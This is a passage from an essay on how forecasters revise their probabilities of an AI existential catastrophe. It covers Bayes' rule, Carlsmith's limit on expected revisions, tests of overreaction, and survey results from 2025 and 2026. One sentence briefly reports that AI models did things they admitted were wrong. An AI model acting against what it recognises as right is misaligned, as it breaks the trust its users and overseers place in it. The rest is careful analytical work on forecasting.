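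News can also make a range wider, which philosophers call dilation. In the example of an AI accident that kills 1,000 people, the reader was unsure whether the ratio for extinction was 0.75 or 5. If she started from exactly 5%, her range would be 3.8% to 20.8% after the accident, and 4.6% to 5.05% if it did not happen. Her belief becomes less precise in both cases because she has to update on a ratio she doesn't know.

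A reader can sometimes make a decision with only a range of probabilities. If she starts with 1% to 10% for an existential catastrophe and applies the ledger's lowest and highest products, she ends up with 0.6% to 25%. A safety measure that is worth its cost whenever the risk is above 0.1% is then justified across her whole range. If another measure is worth its cost only above 5%, her range includes values on both sides of that threshold, and she needs either better evidence or a further rule for choosing.

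## How forecasters have changed their estimates

Hardly anyone works through a ledger like that one. Most people state a probability one year and a different one the next. We can still check whether their revisions are consistent with Bayes' rule without knowing whether AI will cause a catastrophe.

### How much change to expect

In 2023 Joseph Carlsmith wrote that he and others tended to become more worried about AI when a company released a better model, even though they would have predicted such a model beforehand. He argued that a consistent person can't expect this to happen very often. If she puts the probability of an existential catastrophe at 1%, she should think there is at most a 50% chance that her estimate will ever reach 2%, and at most a 10% chance that it will ever reach 10%.

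To see why, suppose she decides to stop revising her estimate the first time it reaches 2%. Her final estimate must still average 1%, because she can't expect evidence to move her in a particular direction on average. Call the chance that she reaches 2% q. Those cases contribute at least q × 2% to the average, and the other cases can't contribute less than zero. So

q × 2% ≤ 1%

and q is at most 1/2. In general, someone at p should give at most a p/r chance to ever reaching a higher estimate r. The same limit applies to pessimists. A person who is 99% sure of catastrophe should give at most a 50% chance to ever falling to 98%, because that would double her probability of survival.

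A forecaster whose estimate doubles from 1% to 2% has not necessarily made a mistake. If she updates correctly and in small steps until she learns the answer, her estimate has a 50% chance of reaching 2% at some point, and in 98% of those cases no catastrophe follows.

The limit is much stricter for people with tiny estimates. The philosopher David Thorstad once put the risk at one in five million, a figure he later called too generous. With that estimate, he should put the chance of ever raising it above 0.2% at no more than one in 10,000. If a new model alone raised his estimate to 1%, he must have put the chance of such a model beforehand at no more than one in 50,000.

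A forecaster's current estimate should equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later, which limits how much it should swing. Someone at 5% should expect at most a 1/3 chance of reaching 15%, and someone at 15% should expect at most a 17/19 chance of falling back to 5%. The chance of going from 5% to 15% and back three times is therefore at most 2.7%. Yet Carlsmith says his worry changes from day to day. Katja Grace suggested to him that people can hold only part of the evidence in mind at once. If so, the average over many days is a better estimate than any single day's.

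Carlsmith found a larger mistake in his 2021 estimate. He had given advanced AI a 65% chance of arriving and an existential catastrophe a 5% chance, which implied a risk of about 8% once such AI exists. But when he imagined facing machines better than people at science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be more frightened than an 8% risk would warrant. If he expected to put the risk at 20% by then (an illustrative figure), his 2021 estimate should have been at least 13%, which is 65% of 20%.

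Fear can also mislead people when the danger feels close. A man with a phobia of flying knows that he will think a crash more likely once he is on the plane, but that is no reason to raise his estimate today. Carlsmith trusts his future self more about AI because he will have seen more by then, though he calls this a judgment.

### Growing more worried on the way to safety

The limit concerns the average revision, so people can still predict which way their estimates will probably move. Someone who is 99% sure that a candidate won an election expects to be surer after reading tomorrow's newspaper. By the same reasoning, a person who thinks an AI catastrophe is unlikely should usually expect to worry less as evidence comes in. Carlsmith allows an exception, based on an example from Grace.

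A passenger in a boat is 80% sure that there is a waterfall two miles ahead. If there isn't one, she will see a sign saying so after the first mile. If there is one, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill her. Her probability of dying is therefore 8%, but there is an 80% chance that she will see no sign and raise it to 10%. She rightly expects to become more worried about dying, even though she thinks she will probably survive.

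A person who thinks that powerful AI will probably arrive and will probably be safe is in a similar position. Each year that progress doesn't stall can raise her estimate, but only a little. If the chance of a rise is 80%, her estimate can grow by a factor of at most 1/0.8, or 1.25, the same factor as the passenger's move from 8% to 10%. If she jumps to 50% when the sign fails to appear, she has learned something else or her 8% was wrong.

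The example also assumes that the passenger can't hear how big the waterfall is until she is nearly there. If safety research gives early clues about how dangerous powerful AI will be, someone who thinks it will be safe should expect reassuring results along the way, and these would offset some of the increase.

Economists have another explanation for revisions that look predictable. Professional forecasts of interest rates and economic growth are biased, and forecasters' revisions help predict their errors. *Learning about the Long Run* (Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2024) shows that these errors aren't necessarily irrational, because Bayesian learners who don't know how the economy works would make the same kinds of error. Two versions of a model can fit short-run movements about equally well and still imply very different long-run trends, so it can take a very long time to learn which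 version is right.

This is compatible with Carlsmith's limit, which applies to what a person expects given her own uncertainty. The forecaster who averaged over slow and rapid AI progress more than doubled her risk estimate after ten benchmark records. She had no reason to expect this beforehand, even if the rises look predictable on a chart of her estimates. She had thought slow progress three times as likely as rapid progress, and under slow progress her estimate would on average have fallen.

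A run of increases in one person's estimate is therefore only weak evidence of bad reasoning. A thousand people's estimates rising together is not much stronger evidence, because they all lived through the same events.

### Comparing movement with learning

A better test uses many questions with unrelated answers. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) compares how much people's estimates move with how much their uncertainty falls. It measures the uncertainty of an estimate p as p(1 − p), which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. It measures movement as the sum of the squared changes in the estimate. For anyone who follows Bayes' rule, the expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

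Two fair coins show how this works. Before the first toss, the probability of two heads is 25%, so the uncertainty is 1/4 × 3/4, or 3/16. If the first coin lands tails, the estimate drops to zero and stays there, a movement of 1/16. If it lands heads, the estimate goes to 50% and then to either 0% or 100%, a movement of 1/16 + 1/4, or 5/16. Each case happens half the time, so the average movement is 3/16, equal to the initial uncertainty.

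The proof takes one line of algebra. When an estimate changes from p to p′, the movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

(2p − 1)(p − p′)

For a Bayesian, this averages zero because the new estimate, p′, equals the old estimate, p, on average. If the average is above zero, estimates tend to move back towards 50%, which happens when people overreact to news or forget what they knew before. If it is below zero, people may be reacting too little.

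Augenblick and Rabin's 2019 manuscript applies the test to 3,408 volunteers who forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. Their estimates moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified, and 64% of them moved too much. The tendency was fairly stable among people who made many forecasts, with a correlation of 0.71 between excess movement in the first and second halves of a year. Prices on the betting exchange Betfair moved only about 5% too much, or 1% excluding very small trades.

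The test can't show whether someone started from the right prior. In simulations, it almost never flagged people who updated correctly from a wrong one. This is a serious limitation for forecasts of AI catastrophe, because much of the disagreement comes from priors.

The test also works differently for small probabilities. When p is near zero, 2p − 1 is close to −1, and the formula reduces to roughly p′ − p, the rise in the estimate. People with low estimates of extinction therefore fail the test if their estimates rise on average, which is again a problem because everyone has seen the same news. Augenblick and Rabin also advise against using the main version of the test on data with a total movement below 3. A change of five percentage points adds only 0.0025, so a panel would need 1,200 such changes to reach 3.

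### Do people react too little?

In older experiments, people made the opposite mistake and updated too little. The psychologist Ward Edwards described two bags of poker chips, one 70% red and the other 70% blue. Somebody picks a bag at random and draws twelve chips, putting each one back, and eight are red. The probability that it is the mostly red bag is 97%, but people typically say 70% to 80%. In Good's units, the draw provides 14.7 decibans of evidence, but an answer of 75% reflects only 4.8.

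Edwards reviewed many such experiments in *Conservatism in human information processing* (1968, republished online in 2013) and concluded that people need two to five observations to change their minds as much as one observation should. He called this conservatism. He thought the main cause was that people judge each observation accurately but combine them badly, which supports the CIA's choice to leave the combining to a formula.

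*Conservatism in a simple probability inference task* (Phillips and Edwards, 1966) found that conservatism decreased as each observation became less diagnostic. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones, both in a controlled experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. Most news about AI is weak evidence about extinction, so readers are more likely to make too much of a single story than too little.

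They may still update too little when they combine the stories, as Edwards' participants did with chips drawn from a bag. But ten benchmark records from one model are not independent of each other, as draws from a bag are. A forecaster who gives those ten records the weight of three updates too much, though the same discount would be too cautious for chips.

Outside the laboratory, the best forecasters change their minds often and by small amounts. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Small steps to accuracy*, studied 515 people who worked alone on 481 questions in a four-year geopolitical tournament. The average participant made two forecasts per question, 20 percentage points apart. The researchers grouped participants by how often and how much they changed their forecasts on one set of questions, then used the Brier score to measure their accuracy on another set. A perfect Brier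 score is zero, and answering 50% to every yes-or-no question earns 0.5.

| Pattern of revisions | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Small and frequent | 0.29 |
| Large and frequent | 0.37 |
| Small and infrequent | 0.39 |
| Large and infrequent | 0.43 |

People who made small changes did better mostly because their first forecasts were better, so they had less to correct. Frequent updaters started no better than others but improved more over time. People who often re-entered the same number did slightly worse, so revisiting a forecast wasn't enough to improve it.

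These findings don't mean that people should shrink their updates on purpose. When Atanasov and colleagues recalculated the final forecasts with every change made 30% smaller, errors grew by up to 4%. Making the changes 20% to 30% larger reduced errors by 0.3%. This is a reason to doubt the newspaper reader's decision to halve her update about a deadly AI accident. However, these forecasters received scores on questions that typically closed within three months, and she has had no such practice on questions about extinction.

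Forgetting old evidence could explain why the same tournament showed both too much movement and a slight underreaction. A person who neglects what she already knew will change her estimate too much with each new report and still end up less certain than all the reports together justify.

### What the AI panels did

The Forecasting Research Institute asked the same people in the summer of 2025, and again in April and May 2026, how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The question is about the size of AI's effect on society, whether good or bad.

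| Group | Average level, 2025 | Average level, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 74% stayed within one level of their earlier answer. Another 15% became much more impressed by AI, rising more than one level, and 11% became much less impressed, falling more than one level, even though AI beat the panel's forecasts on several benchmarks in that period. Some of this must be noise, since people seldom answer a hard question exactly the same way twice.

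The gap between experts and superforecasters fell from 0.36 levels to 0.17. The two camps in the 2023 adversarial collaboration came barely closer to agreeing about catastrophe, but it is easier to agree on AI's importance because new evidence about it appears every year.

Superforecasters' estimates of AI catastrophe have changed much less than AI has. In the 2022 tournament, their median probability of a mass-death catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 2.13%. A forecaster who used the results of the institute's May and June 2026 survey reports superforecaster medians of 0.1% by 2030, 0.88% by 2050 and 2.4% by 2100, and says these are higher than in the survey's earlier rounds. The increase from 2.13% to 2.4% over four years raises the odds by a factor of only 1.13. The comparison is rough because the two groups were not the same people and the 2026 survey tied many of its questions to scenarios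 of AI progress.

The best-known figure from 2022, 0.38%, was superforecasters' estimate for extinction. The 2.4% is for a different outcome, so comparing the two would wrongly suggest that superforecasters now see six times the risk.

Superforecasters badly underestimated AI progress over those four years, but their small change could still be reasonable if they doubt that faster progress makes a mass-death catastrophe much more likely. The change, a factor of 1.13, is also well within the ledger's range for the evidence from 2025 and 2026 alone.

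The 2026 survey also makes it possible to check forecasters' future revisions. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about a smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance and the median superforecaster 70%. Both thought that such a disaster, if it happened, had an even chance of happening by 2035.

A person who held the superforecasters' median estimates would give the smaller disaster a 70% chance, so its happening could raise her estimate for the larger one from 2.4% to at most 3.4%. If it happened by 2035, to which she would give a 35% chance, her estimate could rise to at most 6.9%. If superforecasters raise their estimate to 10% after the first such disaster, then the disaster was much worse than the threshold, they learned something else from it, or their 2026 estimates were too low.

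### Separating news from repairs

One forecaster published his probability of an AI existential catastrophe in 2025 and again in 2026. It rose from 3.38% to 17.42%, which multiplies the odds by 6. His published working shows that most of the increase had nothing to do with the year's news. An update that large based on news alone would be far outside the range of weak evidence.

He starts from eleven claims that would each avert a catastrophe if true, for example that AI won't go far beyond human intelligence or that people will solve the alignment of superintelligent AI. He estimates the chance that each claim is false and multiplies these probabilities. The product, his "inside view", rose from 37.5% to 42.2%, a factor of 1.22 in the odds. He became less confident that intelligence makes AI systems moral, after models did things that they admitted were wrong. But he became more hopeful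 that people would stop a dangerous AI, because the incidents of 2026 had made companies and officials pay attention.

In 2025 he had then cut the inside view by more than a factor of ten. He had applied discounts for humanity's record of surviving predictions of doom, for the lower estimates of superforecasters, and for the apparent calm of AI developers and officials. In 2026 he dropped the discounts for survival and for the insiders' calm, and lowered the weight he gave superforecasters from 80% to 60%. His new estimate is a weighted average of their 0.88% and his own 42.2%:

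0.6 × 0.88% + 0.4 × 42.2% = 17.4%

The table applies different methods to his inside views from both years. It assumes the old discounts multiply the odds by a fixed amount and uses the superforecasters' 2026 figure throughout.

| Method | With the 2025 inside view | With the 2026 inside view |
|---|---|---|
| All the discounts of 2025 | 3.4% | 4.1% |
| Only superforecasters, with 80% weight | 8.2% | 9.1% |
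| Only superforecasters, with 60% weight | 15.5% | 17.4% |

A year of news about the eleven claims raises his estimate by less than two percentage points under either method, while the change of method raises it by 12 or 13. With his new method he would have said about 15.5% in 2025, so he updated on the news with a likelihood ratio of about 1.15.

News and repairs overlap somewhat. He trusts superforecasters less partly because they were surprised by AI's gold-medal performance at the mathematics olympiad, which came after his first estimate. Insiders also stopped being calm. In a July 2026 statement he mentions, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the American government to help slow development. Their warnings should count as evidence of danger if their earlier silence counted as evidence of safety.

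Some of his corrections are also better than others. He now thinks that most past prophets of doom are a poor comparison for AI researchers, which is a defensible choice of reference class. But he adds that humanity's survival is not evidence, because nobody could have observed extinction. Thomas's argument about Jack and Jill shows the flaw in this reasoning. The 0.88% is for a mass-death catastrophe by 2050, a different outcome from the one he is estimating.

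Under Carlsmith's limit, a forecaster whose estimate is 3.38% should give at most a 19% chance that it will ever reach 17.42%. The limit assumes that the first estimate already allowed for every way the forecaster might change his mind, including finding a fault in his method, and few people's estimates do. Carlsmith advises forecasters to admit that the old estimate was wrong and move straight to the better one, rather than moving gradually to look consistent. He did this when he raised his own estimate from 5% to above 10%.

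Repairs to a model also need checking, because people tend to look for faults in whichever part gives an answer they dislike. All three of this forecaster's repairs raised his estimate. He could look just as hard for faults that had made it too high, such as ways for humanity to survive that are missing from his list of eleven. He took that list from a debate with a man who puts the risk at about 50%.
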